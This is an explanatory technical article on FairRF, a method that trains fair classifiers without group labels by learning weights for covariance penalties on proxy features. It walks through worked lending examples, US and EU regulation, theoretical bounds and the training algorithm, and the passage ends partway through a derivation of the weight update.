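# Learning how strongly to penalise each proxy feature when training a fair classifier without group labels

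## Proxy features, missing group labels and how unfairness is measured

A classifier is a program trained on past examples to sort cases into categories, such as loan applicants who are likely or unlikely to repay. Fair classification is the branch of machine learning that tries to make classifiers treat groups of people equally. Most of its methods require data on which group each person belongs to. This information is often unavailable, so a smaller line of research uses ordinary features that are statistically linked to group membership, such as postcode or marital status. One approach penalises the classifier during training for any link between its predictions and these features, while learning how much of the penalty to assign to each feature. Zhao, Dai and colleagues introduced the best-known version, FairRF, in *Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes* (2022).

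An unrelated method, also called *FairRF* (d'Alosio, Hort and colleagues, 2026), uses an evolutionary search to tune random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees) for both accuracy and fairness. Its "RF" stands for random forest, while the 2022 paper's stands for related features. The method needs each person's race or sex as an input and flips the recorded value in part of the training data, so it cannot be used without that information.

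### A lender that never asks about race

The sensitive attribute, written $S$, is the characteristic with respect to which a classifier should be fair, such as race or sex. A group label is a person's recorded value of $S$. A proxy feature is an ordinary input feature that is statistically linked to $S$; the FairRF paper calls it a "related feature". *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2024) gives the zip code as an example. People of the same origin tend to live in the same neighbourhoods, so a model given zip codes has indirect information about race.

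Suppose a lender has 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Of the group A applicants, 80 live in the north of the city and 20 in the south. Of the group B applicants, 20 live in the north and 80 in the south. The lender's model has no field for group, but northern addresses were associated with repayment in its training data, and it now approves 70% of northern applicants and 40% of southern ones. Group A gets 56 approvals in the north and 8 in the south, while group B gets 14 and 32. The overall approval rates are therefore 64% for group A and 46% for group B, even though the model treats the two groups identically within each district.

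Whether that is unfair depends partly on why the address predicts repayment. A large employer in the south may have closed, or earlier loan officers may have given southern applicants worse terms, which led to more defaults in the records. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between these causes, because it uses any feature that improves the predictions.

Proxies also differ between populations. Zhao and colleagues cite research on US prisons, where the black and Hispanic populations have a larger share of young people. Age is therefore a proxy for race in data from that setting, though few people would guess this from the feature's name.

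### The two gaps

Researchers have proposed many measures of group fairness. The FairRF experiments use two, and both come out of a small table of counts for the same imaginary lender:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Approved | 64 | 46 |
| Would repay (true label positive) | 60 | 50 |
| Would repay, and approved | 48 | 35 |

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the groups in the rate of positive decisions. Here it is 64/100 − 46/100 = 0.18. The equal opportunity gap is the same difference, measured only among people whose true label is positive: 48/60 − 35/50 = 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. In symbols, with $y$ for the true label, $\hat{y}$ for the prediction and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average,

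$$\Delta_{DP} = |\mathbb{E}(\hat{y} \mid S=A) - \mathbb{E}(\hat{y} \mid S=B)|$$

$$\Delta_{EO} = |\mathbb{E}(\hat{y} \mid S=A,\, y=1) - \mathbb{E}(\hat{y} \mid S=B,\, y=1)|$$

Zero is the ideal for both, but a model can't always reach both zeros without making mistakes on purpose. A perfect predictor would approve exactly the 60 people in group A and the 50 in group B who would repay. Its equal opportunity gap would be zero and its demographic parity gap 0.10. Someone who thinks past discrimination has distorted the labels has a reason to care more about demographic parity, since the other measure takes those labels at face value. (In real lending the labels have a further problem: nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.)

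In the FairRF paper, $\hat{y}$ is the predicted probability of a positive label, so the gaps it reports are differences in average score. A lender cares about decisions, and the gap in approval rates can be very different from the gap in average score. If everyone in group A scored 0.51 and everyone in group B scored 0.49, the gap in average score would be 0.02, but a lender with a cut-off of 0.5 would approve all of group A and none of group B.

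### Why the group labels are missing

Both formulas need $S$. Without group labels a lender can't even find out whether it has a gap, let alone close it.

Group labels are sometimes missing because, as Kenfack and colleagues point out, nobody asked users for their gender when collecting the data. Sometimes people decline to answer. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, mention people who leave their gender out of a health survey because it seems irrelevant, and job applicants who withhold it in a field dominated by the other sex because they fear discrimination. The resulting labels are incomplete, and people who withhold theirs may well differ from those who don't.

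In US consumer credit, the law itself limits lenders' access to group labels. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* generally bars a creditor from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. However, lenders must collect some of this information for loans secured on the applicant's home, and many must do so for small-business credit. A lender may also ask as part of a formal self-test of its compliance, provided it tells applicants that they need not answer. For a credit card or a car loan, the lender therefore normally has no labels, or at best those of the people who volunteered them.

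Other parts of Regulation B changed in 2026. According to the CFPB's summary on its *12 CFR Part 1002* page, a final rule of 22 April removed the "effects test" and declared that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Casey (2026), in the Associated Press article *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections*, described disparate impact as the effect of policies that look neutral but tend to harm certain groups disproportionately. The postcode model above fits that description. The amended rules took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. None of the changes the CFPB lists lifts the ban on asking. A second rule, of 1 May, narrowed the small-business exception by removing merchant cash advances, small-dollar transactions and agricultural loans from it, so fewer lenders will have labels from that source.

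Two lawsuits challenge the April rule. Fair-housing groups and others filed the first in Washington on 27 May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and the written arguments run until 12 January 2027. The second was filed in Massachusetts on 29 October. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs, announced it in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). As of early December 2026, US lenders still can't freely collect group labels outside mortgages and small-business credit, so the labels are as scarce as before. Regulation B no longer treats an unintended disparity as a violation, which gives lenders less legal reason to look for proxy effects.

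Europe, by contrast, has cautiously made it easier to use sensitive data to correct bias. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts the collection of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religious belief and some other characteristics. Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 made an exception that let providers of "high-risk" AI systems process such data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a. The change has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the privacy association IAPP. The exception now also covers deployers of high-risk systems (organisations that use a system without having built it), as well as providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

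The processing must be strictly necessary. The organisation must secure the data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. It must also record why other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not have served the same purpose. That last condition bears on methods like FairRF, because a European developer who wants group labels presumably has to explain why ordinary proxy features would not be enough. This is hard to do without group labels, which are needed to measure what the proxies miss. Article 4a permits the newly covered organisations to process such data but does not require them to look for bias. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the duties on high-risk systems have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as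 employment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products.

### Loss, penalty and the three data sets

Training a classifier means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to minimise a loss function, which summarises the model's errors on the training examples as a single number. FairRF uses binary cross-entropy, the common choice for yes-or-no labels. For a person whose true label is positive, the loss is $-\ln \hat{y}$, where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted probability of a positive label. A prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a prediction of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a confident mistake of 0.1 gives 2.30. For a negative label, the loss is $-\ln(1-\hat{y})$. The classification loss, $\mathcal{L}_{cls}$, is the sum of these losses over everyone in the training data.

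Group membership appears nowhere in that sum. The way to bring fairness in is to add a second term that grows as the predictions become less fair:

$$\text{total} = \mathcal{L}_{cls} + \eta \cdot \text{penalty}$$

$\eta$ is the penalty strength. Suppose training could end at either of two models, one with a classification loss of 0.40 and a penalty of 0.20, the other with 0.43 and 0.05. At $\eta = 0.1$ the totals are 0.420 and 0.435, so training ends at the first model, which is more accurate. At $\eta = 0.3$ they are 0.460 and 0.445, so it ends at the second, which is fairer. With group labels, the penalty could directly measure the link between $S$ and the predictions, but FairRF has to build it from proxy features.

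The training procedure can't choose $\eta$ for itself. If it were free to make the total as small as possible by changing $\eta$ too, it would set $\eta$ to zero and the penalty would vanish. So developers split their data. They fit the parameters on the training set, once for each of several values of $\eta$, and compare the resulting models on a validation set that played no part in the fitting. The winner of such a comparison will usually look a little better than it is, since luck helped it win, and for that reason developers keep a third portion, the test set, for one final measurement. Zhao and colleagues split their data 5:2:3 between training, validation and test. (How to compare models for fairness when the validation set has no group labels either is a difficulty of its own.)

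### What the developer does not know

Three public data sets recur in this research. All three include group labels, which researchers can hide during training and then use to measure gaps between groups. In the versions that Zhao and colleagues describe, Adult has 45,221 records and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the sensitive attribute. COMPAS has 11,750 US criminal records and is used to predict reoffending, with race as the sensitive attribute. LSAC has 65,307 records from 25 US law schools and is used to predict who passes the bar exam, with sex as the sensitive attribute.

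For each data set, the researchers used earlier analyses or domain knowledge to choose a candidate set, the list of proxy features to penalise. For Adult they listed age, relationship and marital status. For COMPAS they listed a risk score, a text version of that score, and sex; for LSAC, race, year and residence. The developer decides which attribute is sensitive, so the same column can be the sensitive attribute in one data set and a proxy in another. For example, sex is a proxy for race in COMPAS, while race is a proxy for sex in LSAC.

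Making a list like this takes only some knowledge of the field, but the list doesn't show how strongly each feature is linked to the sensitive attribute. Relationship status and age may both be linked to sex, but a developer without group labels can't measure how much stronger one link is than the other. The list may also include features with no real link to the sensitive attribute and leave out some that have one.

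The bluntest response to suspected proxy features is to delete them all from the inputs, which Zhao and colleagues tried as a comparison. Accuracy fell from 0.856 to 0.801 on Adult, from 0.681 to 0.595 on COMPAS and from 0.805 to 0.763 on LSAC. Deletion also did not reliably improve fairness. On Adult, the demographic parity gap shrank from 0.089 to 0.071, but the equal opportunity gap grew from 0.046 to 0.124. The deleted features evidently contained a lot of legitimate information about income.

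Penalising a feature is gentler than deleting it, because the model can still use it, but penalising every candidate heavily causes a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues reason that penalising a feature strongly linked to $S$ does much to separate the predictions from $S$, while penalising a weakly linked one does little for fairness and may add noise to the predictions. The strong proxies should therefore get most of the penalty. FairRF has to learn how to divide the penalty during training, by adjusting the model and the weights in turn, without access to $S$, which would show which proxies are strong.

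## Building a penalty that separates predictions from the proxy features

According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), firms in regulated fields such as lending usually remove a feature that they suspect stands in for race or sex. Removal makes the predictions worse, but keeping the feature unchanged carries legal risk. Sharma, who works at the US lender Upstart, proposes adjusting the feature's values instead. For example, the length of an applicant's credit history helps to predict repayment but also reveals age. A lender could trim the values so that they no longer identify older applicants but still carry some information about repayment.

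FairRF leaves the feature unchanged and penalises the model if its predictions rise or fall with it. If the imaginary lender instead deleted the applicant's district but kept the branch where the applicant opened an account, the predictions could still follow the district, because the branch is correlated with it. The penalty applies to any link between the predictions and the district, whichever input creates it. Keeping the district as an input also makes it easier for the model to reduce the penalty. If the branch raises northern scores by 0.1 on average, a model that has the district can subtract 0.1 from every northern score and still use the branch to rank people within each district.

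### From correlation to a penalty

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise together. For each person, take the feature's distance from its mean and the prediction's distance from its mean, and multiply them. The covariance is the average of these products. The Pearson correlation, $\rho$, divides it by the two standard deviations, $\sigma$, which measure how widely each quantity varies:

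$$\rho_{x,\hat{y}} = \frac{\text{cov}(x,\hat{y})}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_{\hat{y}}}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1. It is zero if the two quantities have no linear relationship, meaning that the best-fitting straight line through their values is flat.

FairRF's decorrelation penalty for proxy feature $j$ is the size of the covariance, summed over the $n$ people in the data instead of averaged:

$$R_j = \left|\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_{ij}-\mu_j)(\hat{y}_i-\mu_{\hat{y}})\right|$$

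Here $x_{ij}$ is person $i$'s value of the feature, and $\mu_j$ and $\mu_{\hat{y}}$ are the means of the feature and the predictions. The total fairness penalty is $\sum_j \lambda_j R_j$, where the $\lambda_j$ are the feature weights that FairRF learns. $R_j$ depends on the feature's units, so measuring age in months instead of years makes it twelve times as large. Developers therefore need to put the features on a common scale before comparing penalties.

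The idea comes from *Fairness Constraints* by Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), who had group labels and could use the sensitive attribute directly. They wanted classifiers to satisfy the "80% rule", a US employment guideline under which one group's rate of positive decisions should be at least 80% of the other's. That ratio is hard to train on because it changes only when somebody's decision switches between rejection and approval, so most small adjustments to the model don't affect it.

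Zafar and colleagues replaced the ratio with the covariance between $S$ and each person's signed distance from the decision boundary, meaning how far the person is from the boundary and on which side. The covariance changes smoothly as training adjusts the classifier. For the simpler classifiers they studied, it also makes the problem convex, so training can't get stuck at a solution that is only better than nearby ones. They minimised the classification loss while keeping the covariance below a chosen limit, and noted that the limit could be rewritten as a penalty added to the loss. FairRF uses the penalty form, with the predicted probability in place of the distance and a proxy feature in place of $S$. It usually trains a neural network, which makes the problem non-convex.

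### What zero covariance with the sensitive attribute would mean

With group labels, the covariance penalty has a simple meaning. Let $S$ be 1 for group A and 0 for group B, let $p$ be the share of people in group A, and let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the groups' average scores. The average of $S\hat{y}$ is $p\,m_A$, since group B contributes nothing. The product of the two separate averages is $p\,[p\,m_A + (1-p)\,m_B]$. The covariance is the difference between them:

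$$\text{cov}(S,\hat{y}) = p(1-p)(m_A - m_B)$$

The covariance is therefore zero exactly when the average scores are equal, which is how the FairRF experiments measure demographic parity. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) uses the same factor $p(1-p)$ when rewriting the parity gap in approval rates.

The factor also makes the penalty weaker for small groups. A gap of 0.20 in average score gives a covariance of 0.050 if the groups are equal in size, 0.018 if one group is 10% of the population and 0.002 if it is 1%. At a fixed strength, the penalty therefore does much less to close the gap when one group is 1% of the population than when the groups are equal in size. It is also weaker for a yes-or-no proxy that few people have.

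### What decorrelating one proxy guarantees

FairRF is trained without $S$, so Zhao and colleagues use geometry to argue that removing the link between the predictions and a proxy also weakens the link between the predictions and $S$.

The first step is to standardise each variable by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Each variable is then a list of $n$ numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in $n$-dimensional space. The correlation between two variables equals the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so the arrows point the same way when the variables are perfectly correlated and are at right angles when they are uncorrelated.

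Now take three arrows, for $S$, the proxy and the predictions. Let $\alpha$ be the angle between $S$ and the proxy, and $\beta$ the angle between the proxy and the predictions. These two angles don't fix the third, but they limit it. If the proxy is close to $S$ and the predictions are at right angles to the proxy, the predictions can't be far from a right angle to $S$. The theorem states the limits:

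$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) \;\le\; \rho_{S,\hat{y}} \;\le\; \cos(\alpha-\beta)$$

If training succeeds completely, $\beta$ is 90° and the limits become $\pm\sin\alpha$. Since $\cos\alpha$ is the correlation $\rho$ between the proxy and $S$, this gives

$$|\rho_{S,\hat{y}}| \le \sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

The limit falls slowly as the proxy gets better:

| Correlation of the proxy with $S$ | Angle between them | Largest possible correlation of the predictions with $S$ |
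|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.44 |
| 0.58 | 55° | 0.81 |
| 0.30 | 73° | 0.95 |

All these figures assume perfect decorrelation. If the predictions still have a correlation of 0.1 with the proxy, the limit for a proxy at 0.90 rises from 0.44 to 0.52.

Zhao and colleagues note that the predictions' correlation with $S$ approaches zero when the proxy's correlation with $S$ is close to 1. Their own features have much weaker correlations. In the examples they list, the feature most correlated with sex in the Adult income data is relationship status, at 0.58, and the feature most correlated with race in the COMPAS criminal records is "Duration", at 0.30.

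With two groups of equal size and scores whose standard deviation is 0.3, a correlation of 0.81 corresponds to a gap of 0.49 between the groups' average scores. The unpenalised model on Adult had a gap of only 0.089. So at realistic proxy strengths, the theorem doesn't rule out the penalty making the gap several times larger.

This could happen to the lender. District and group have a correlation of 0.6, since 80% of group A live in the north and 80% of group B in the south. Suppose the inputs also include the applicant's school, which reveals the group exactly. The model could then approve 20 of the 80 group A applicants in the north, all 20 in the south, and nobody from group B. The approval rate would be 20% in both districts, so the decisions would be uncorrelated with district. But group A's approval rate would be 40% and group B's zero, a gap of 0.4, which is more than twice the original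 0.18.

This requires an input outside the candidate set that distinguishes the groups within a district. Without one, equal average scores across the two districts would force equal average scores across the groups, even with a correlation of only 0.6. How well the penalty works therefore depends at least as much on which inputs the developer left out of the candidate set as on how strong the proxies in it are.

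### Several proxies at once

For several proxies, Zhao and colleagues take the limit set by the strongest one and say that the true range is usually narrower. One can calculate the narrower range exactly. Split $S$ into two parts: the best prediction of $S$ from a weighted sum of all the proxies, and the remainder. Predictions that are uncorrelated with every proxy are also uncorrelated with any weighted sum of them, so they can be linked to $S$ only through the remainder. Let $R^2$ be the share of the variance of $S$ that the proxies jointly explain. (This is the usual symbol from regression, unrelated to the penalty $R_j$.) Then

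$$|\rho_{S,\hat{y}}| \le \sqrt{1-R^2}$$

With a single proxy, $R^2$ is $\rho^2$. Two proxies that each have a correlation of 0.6 with $S$ and none with each other explain 72% of the variance of $S$, which lowers the limit from 0.80 with one proxy to 0.53. If the second proxy nearly duplicates the first, it explains almost nothing new and the limit hardly changes. The COMPAS candidate set contains such a pair, a risk score and a text version of the same score.

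Adding weak proxies doesn't help much either. For Adult, Zhao and colleagues list correlations with sex of 0.58 for relationship status, 0.14 for type of employer, 0.06 for education and 0.05 for age. If these four features were uncorrelated, they would explain 36% of the variance in sex, and the limit would be 0.80, compared with 0.81 for relationship status alone. The calculation also counts only proxies that training has decorrelated from the predictions, and FairRF can give a listed proxy a weight of zero, in which case it may not count.

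### Low covariance without fair decisions

The difficulty so far comes from using a proxy in place of the sensitive attribute $S$. Covariance also has weaknesses that would remain even if the developer had $S$.

Covariance is correlation multiplied by the standard deviations of the feature and the predictions. Zhao and colleagues call this multiplier constant, but only the feature's standard deviation is fixed. The predictions' standard deviation changes during training, so a model can lower the penalty by making its predictions vary less. Suppose it scores every applicant either 0.9 or 0.1, then moves these scores to 0.54 and 0.46. The covariance with every feature shrinks by 90%, but the correlations and all decisions at a cut-off of 0.5 stay the same.

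The classification loss discourages this because it is lower when a correct prediction is more confident. For an applicant who repays, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.62 when the score drops from 0.9 to 0.54. With a large enough $\eta$, however, the reduction in the penalty can outweigh that increase. The usual measurements would not reveal the problem, because accuracy depends only on the decisions and wouldn't change, while the gap in average score would shrink by 90% and look like a large gain in fairness. Dividing the penalty by the standard deviation of the predictions would prevent the problem, and measuring the gap in decisions would at least expose it.

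Covariance also misses relationships that aren't straight lines. Consider 300 applicants of three ages:

| Age | Group A | Group B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 80 | 0.3 |
| 45 | 80 | 20 | 0.8 |
| 65 | 50 | 50 | 0.3 |

Age has a correlation of 0.24 with membership of group A, so a developer might well list it as a proxy. The score depends entirely on age, but its covariance with age is zero because the youngest and oldest applicants are equally far from the mean age and have the same score. The average score is 0.57 in group A and 0.37 in group B, and a cut-off of 0.5 approves 53% of group A and 13% of group B. A developer can avoid this failure by replacing age with a yes-or-no feature for each age band and penalising each one separately.

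The same weakness affects the choice of proxies. Sharma gives the example of a feature that is 0 for everyone outside a group and 1 for some of its members. If the group is half the population and 5% of its members have the value 1, the correlation is only 0.16, even though everyone with that value belongs to the group. Sharma's alternative test finds the range of values where group members are most concentrated, which requires group labels or at least estimates of them.

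A third weakness is the mismatch between average scores and decisions described earlier, which can remain even when the averages are exactly equal. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.6, while half of group B score 0.9 and the other half 0.3. Both averages are 0.6, so the covariance with $S$ is zero. A cut-off of 0.5 approves all of group A and half of group B. Raising it to 0.7 still approves half of group B but nobody in group A, so group A is now at a disadvantage. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in a footnote to the longer version of *Fairness Constraints* that equal approval rates imply a covariance near zero, but not the reverse. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) partly addresses this by adding a second constraint that keeps the spread of scores similar in the two groups. That constraint would rule out this example, but it also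 needs group labels.

Lohaus and colleagues showed that adding a constant to every score leaves the covariance between the scores and the sensitive attribute unchanged, even though it can move many people across the cut-off. They also trained classifiers of varying complexity on 1,000 people from the Adult dataset while limiting this covariance. A stricter limit reduced the gap in decisions for simple models but had almost no effect for complex ones. Their explanation is that a flexible model can satisfy the limit by greatly changing the scores of a few selected people, which shifts the group averages but hardly changes the approval rates.

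FairRF is less vulnerable to that trick than the method Lohaus and colleagues tested, because its scores are probabilities between 0 and 1 rather than distances from the decision boundary, which can be arbitrarily large. A few people therefore can't shift an average very far. But FairRF's standard classifier is a neural network, which is flexible enough to adjust scores without changing many decisions.

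Finally, the penalty doesn't target equal opportunity, because $R_j$ covers everyone in the data, not only people with positive labels. If repayment rates differed between districts, the penalty would push even the perfect predictor described earlier towards mistakes, although that predictor has no equal opportunity gap. *Fairness Risks for Group-Conditionally Missing Demographics* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) criticises FairRF because its correlation penalty isn't tailored to a particular measure of group fairness.

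To equalise error rates instead of approval rates, Zafar and colleagues use separate covariance terms, each calculated from the relevant errors. A developer without group labels could use part of this idea by calculating $R_j$ only over people with positive labels, since the training data include $y$ even when they lack $S$. The published version of FairRF doesn't do this.

### When fairness for a proxy carries over

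Predictions can still depend on $S$ even when they are fully independent of the proxy, a stricter condition than zero covariance because the whole distribution of scores, and not just the average, must be the same for every value of the proxy. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) prove this with a counterexample in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*. They call the result folklore, meaning that specialists probably knew it already, but they could find no published proof.

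Their example has two equally large groups, plus and minus, and one feature $x$ between 0 and 1. In the plus group, 80% of people have values spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, and the other 20% from 0.75 to 1. In the minus group, 60% lie between 0.5 and 0.75 and 40% between 0.75 and 1. The proxy guesses plus if $x$ is at most 0.5 and minus otherwise, which is the best possible guess from $x$. It is right for 90% of people and has a correlation of 0.82 with the true group, well above anything in the FairRF data sets.

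The target is $x$ itself. To make the predictions fair with respect to the proxy, the model adds 0.3 to $x$ for everyone it guesses to be plus and subtracts 0.2 for everyone else. Predictions in both guessed groups are now spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.8, so they are independent of the proxy. They still differ between the true groups. 40% of the plus group have a prediction between 0.3 and 0.55, against 60% of the minus group. This is because the fifth of the plus group whom the proxy misclassifies have high values of $x$ and keep high predictions, which raises the plus group's predictions overall.

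The example refutes any general guarantee, but the adjustment still removed most of the gap between the groups. Before the adjustment, the average prediction was 0.375 for the plus group and 0.725 for the minus group. Afterwards the averages are 0.575 and 0.525, so the gap has shrunk from 0.35 to 0.05 and changed direction. A developer who checked the result against the proxy would find no gap. Wang and colleagues warn that a weak or wrong proxy can make a model's bias look smaller than it is, as here, or larger.

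In *Proxy Fairness*, Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018) at Google tested how often proxies help in real data. They added one adjustable number to a trained classifier's scores for each proxy group, rather than using a covariance penalty, and tuned those numbers on the training data until the classifier was fairer to the proxy groups. They then measured unfairness for the true groups on test data.

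Most of their experiments aimed for "accurate coverage", meaning that each group's rate of positive predictions matches its rate of positive labels. Some aimed for equal opportunity. The table gives the average error across the true groups, in percentage points. Its last column gives the result of the same correction using the true groups instead of the proxies.

| Goal | True groups | Proxy groups | Uncorrected | Corrected with proxies | Corrected with true groups |
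|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate coverage | Business size | Number of photos | 9.28 | 6.63 | 0.31 |
| Accurate coverage | 500 content providers | 100 provider-size bands | 16.11 | 13.94 | 6.31 |
| Accurate coverage | 16 world regions | Chain business or not | 4.49 | 4.14 | 2.57 |
| Accurate coverage | Sex (Adult) | Race | 2.82 | 1.47 | 0.48 |
| Accurate coverage | Race (Adult) | Sex | 3.73 | 2.23 | 2.14 |
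| Equal opportunity | Sex (Adult) | Race | 6.04 | 5.58 | 0.43 |
| Equal opportunity | Race (Adult) | Sex | 8.66 | 8.53 | 4.71 |

The proxies reduced the error in every row, but usually by much less than the true groups did. The researchers were surprised by how well race and sex substituted for each other on accurate coverage, despite having no obvious connection. They barely helped for equal opportunity. The small improvement for sex may have nothing to do with fairness, because the error fell further, to 5.40, when the researchers tuned the same race adjustments purely for accuracy. The researchers suspect that equal opportunity is more fragile because it depends on how the labels are distributed within each group.

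More proxy groups didn't always help. A further experiment used 35 countries as proxies for 24 languages. The average error across languages fell from 12.05 to 0.28 on the training data but rose from 24.02 to 25.25 on the test data, because many groups were too small to give reliable adjustments. Correcting with the languages themselves failed in the same way.

These results support FairRF only indirectly. None of the experiments aimed at demographic parity, the measure closest to the covariance penalty, and accurate coverage is an easier goal because it rarely conflicts with accuracy.

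Gupta and colleagues also explain geometrically when a proxy helps. They treat each possible setting of the model's parameters as a point in a space. One region of this space contains the models that are fair to the true groups, and another contains those that are fair to the proxy groups. Training with proxies moves the model from its most accurate point to the nearest point in the proxy region. If the regions overlap enough around that point, the model becomes fair to the true groups too, though it may lose more accuracy than necessary. If the original model was already fair to the true groups, the move needlessly reduces accuracy. If the regions don't overlap at all, the move can make both fairness and accuracy worse.

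For covariance constraints on a linear score, this last case can't arise. A model that gives everyone the same score has zero covariance with the proxies and with $S$, so the regions always share at least that point. Gupta and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the shape of the regions and of the loss, training with proxies never takes the model further from the overlap. But a model can move closer to the overlap and still become less fair. They conclude that a few loose proxy constraints are fairly safe, while a larger set of strict ones might reduce fairness for the true groups. The $R^2$ formula, however, supports using more proxies, because every extra proxy that training fully decorrelates can only tighten the limit. A developer with a long candidate set therefore has reason to include many proxies but not to penalise all of them heavily.

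## Updating the feature weights and the model in turn

FairRF has a fixed total weight to divide among the proxy features, so it can penalise one more heavily only by penalising others less. With $K$ features in the candidate set, Zhao and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{cls} + \eta\sum_{j=1}^{K}\lambda_j R_j + \beta\sum_{j=1}^{K}\lambda_j^2 \qquad \text{with } \lambda_j \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_{j=1}^{K}\lambda_j = 1$$

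over both the model's parameters and the weights. Only the third term is new. Its $\beta$ is the spread parameter (it has nothing to do with the angle $\beta$ in the geometric argument above).

Requiring the weights to sum to one keeps the penalty from vanishing. No $R_j$ is negative, so without this requirement, setting every weight to zero would minimise the penalty, and training would produce an ordinary classifier.

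The third term keeps the weight from concentrating on one feature. If $\beta$ were zero, each unit of weight on feature $j$ would add $\eta R_j$ to the objective, however much weight the feature already had. The objective would then be lowest with all the weight on the feature with the smallest $R_j$, which Zhao and colleagues call a trivial solution. The sum of squares penalises this concentration. With three features, it is 1 when one feature has all the weight and 0.33 when the weights are equal.

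Zhao and colleagues chose to minimise over the weights. They say that they have no other information for setting them, and that a good penalty should not reduce accuracy much. However, a small $R_j$ means only that the predictions have little to do with feature $j$, not that the feature is a good proxy for $S$. Some other methods use a maximising update, which moves weight towards the largest penalties.

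### One round of training

The algorithm has six steps:

1. Train the model from random starting parameters on the classification loss alone.
2. Set every feature weight to $1/K$.
3. Hold the weights fixed and take several gradient steps on the model, with the penalty included.
4. Calculate $R_j$ for every proxy feature from the model's current predictions.
5. Hold the model fixed and solve for the weights exactly.
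6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the model stops changing.

Zhao and colleagues train on the classification loss first because the penalty would otherwise give noisy signals. An untrained network's scores are unrelated to repayment, so their covariance with age or district arises by chance from the starting parameters.

They also describe the starting weights as a rough estimate of each feature's importance, which suggests that a developer could set them using domain knowledge. But step 5 calculates the weights from the current $R_j$ and ignores the previous weights, so the developer's estimate directly affects only the first round of gradient steps. To give it a lasting influence, one could replace $\lambda_j^2$ in the objective with $(\lambda_j - \lambda_j^0)^2$, where $\lambda_j^0$ is the estimate. If the estimates are all equal, this gives the same weights as the original formula.

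In step 3, the penalty pushes each person's score up or down according to their feature values. If the covariance with a feature is positive, the penalty pushes scores down for people above the feature's mean and up for people below it. The push is proportional to the person's distance from the mean and to $\eta\lambda_j$.

The imaginary lender shows how much this does. Suppose its model sees only the district, half the applicants live in each, and 70% of northern and 40% of southern applicants in the training data repaid. Code the district as +1 for north and −1 for south, and average both the loss and the penalty over applicants instead of summing them. Without a penalty, the best scores are simply the repayment rates. With one, the best score $a$ for a district with repayment rate $p$ satisfies

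$$\frac{a-p}{a(1-a)} = \mp\,\eta\lambda$$

with the minus sign for the north and the plus sign for the south, as long as the northern score stays higher. Solving this for several values of $\eta\lambda$ gives:

| $\eta\lambda$ | Northern score | Southern score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| 0.1 | 0.678 | 0.424 | 0.254 |
| 0.3 | 0.630 | 0.475 | 0.155 |
| 0.61 or more | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0 |

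Zhao and colleagues used $\eta = 0.3$ in their main experiments. If the district were one of three proxies with equal weights, $\eta\lambda$ would be 0.1 and the difference between districts would shrink by about 15%. Even if the district had all the weight, the difference would only halve. The guarantees in the previous section assumed perfect decorrelation, which a penalty of this strength does not guarantee.

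The last row is a consequence of the absolute value in $R_j$. The push keeps its full size as the covariance shrinks, so a strong enough penalty removes the covariance completely. But the push reverses direction abruptly at zero, so gradient steps of a fixed size tend to jump back and forth across it. *FairITR* (2026), a method for choosing treatments for patients, requires the sensitive attribute as an input and instead penalises the average squared covariance between that attribute and the model's outputs. The push from a squared penalty weakens as the covariance shrinks, which makes training smoother, but in an example like the lender's the covariance would never quite reach zero.

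### Solving for the weights

In step 5 the model is fixed, so the classification loss is a constant. Zhao and colleagues choose the weights that minimise

$$\sum_j \lambda_j R_j + \beta\sum_j\lambda_j^2$$

Increasing the weight $\lambda_j$ of feature $j$ raises this sum at the rate $R_j + 2\beta\lambda_j$. If a feature with positive weight had a higher rate than another feature, moving a little weight from the first to the second would reduce the sum. At the minimum, therefore, all features with positive weight have the same rate, and any feature with zero weight has a rate at least as high.

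The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard test for a minimum under constraints, express this formally. They introduce a number $v$ for the rule that the weights sum to one, and a number $u_j \ge 0$ for each rule that $\lambda_j$ can't be negative:

$$R_j + 2\beta\lambda_j - u_j + v = 0, \qquad u_j\lambda_j = 0$$

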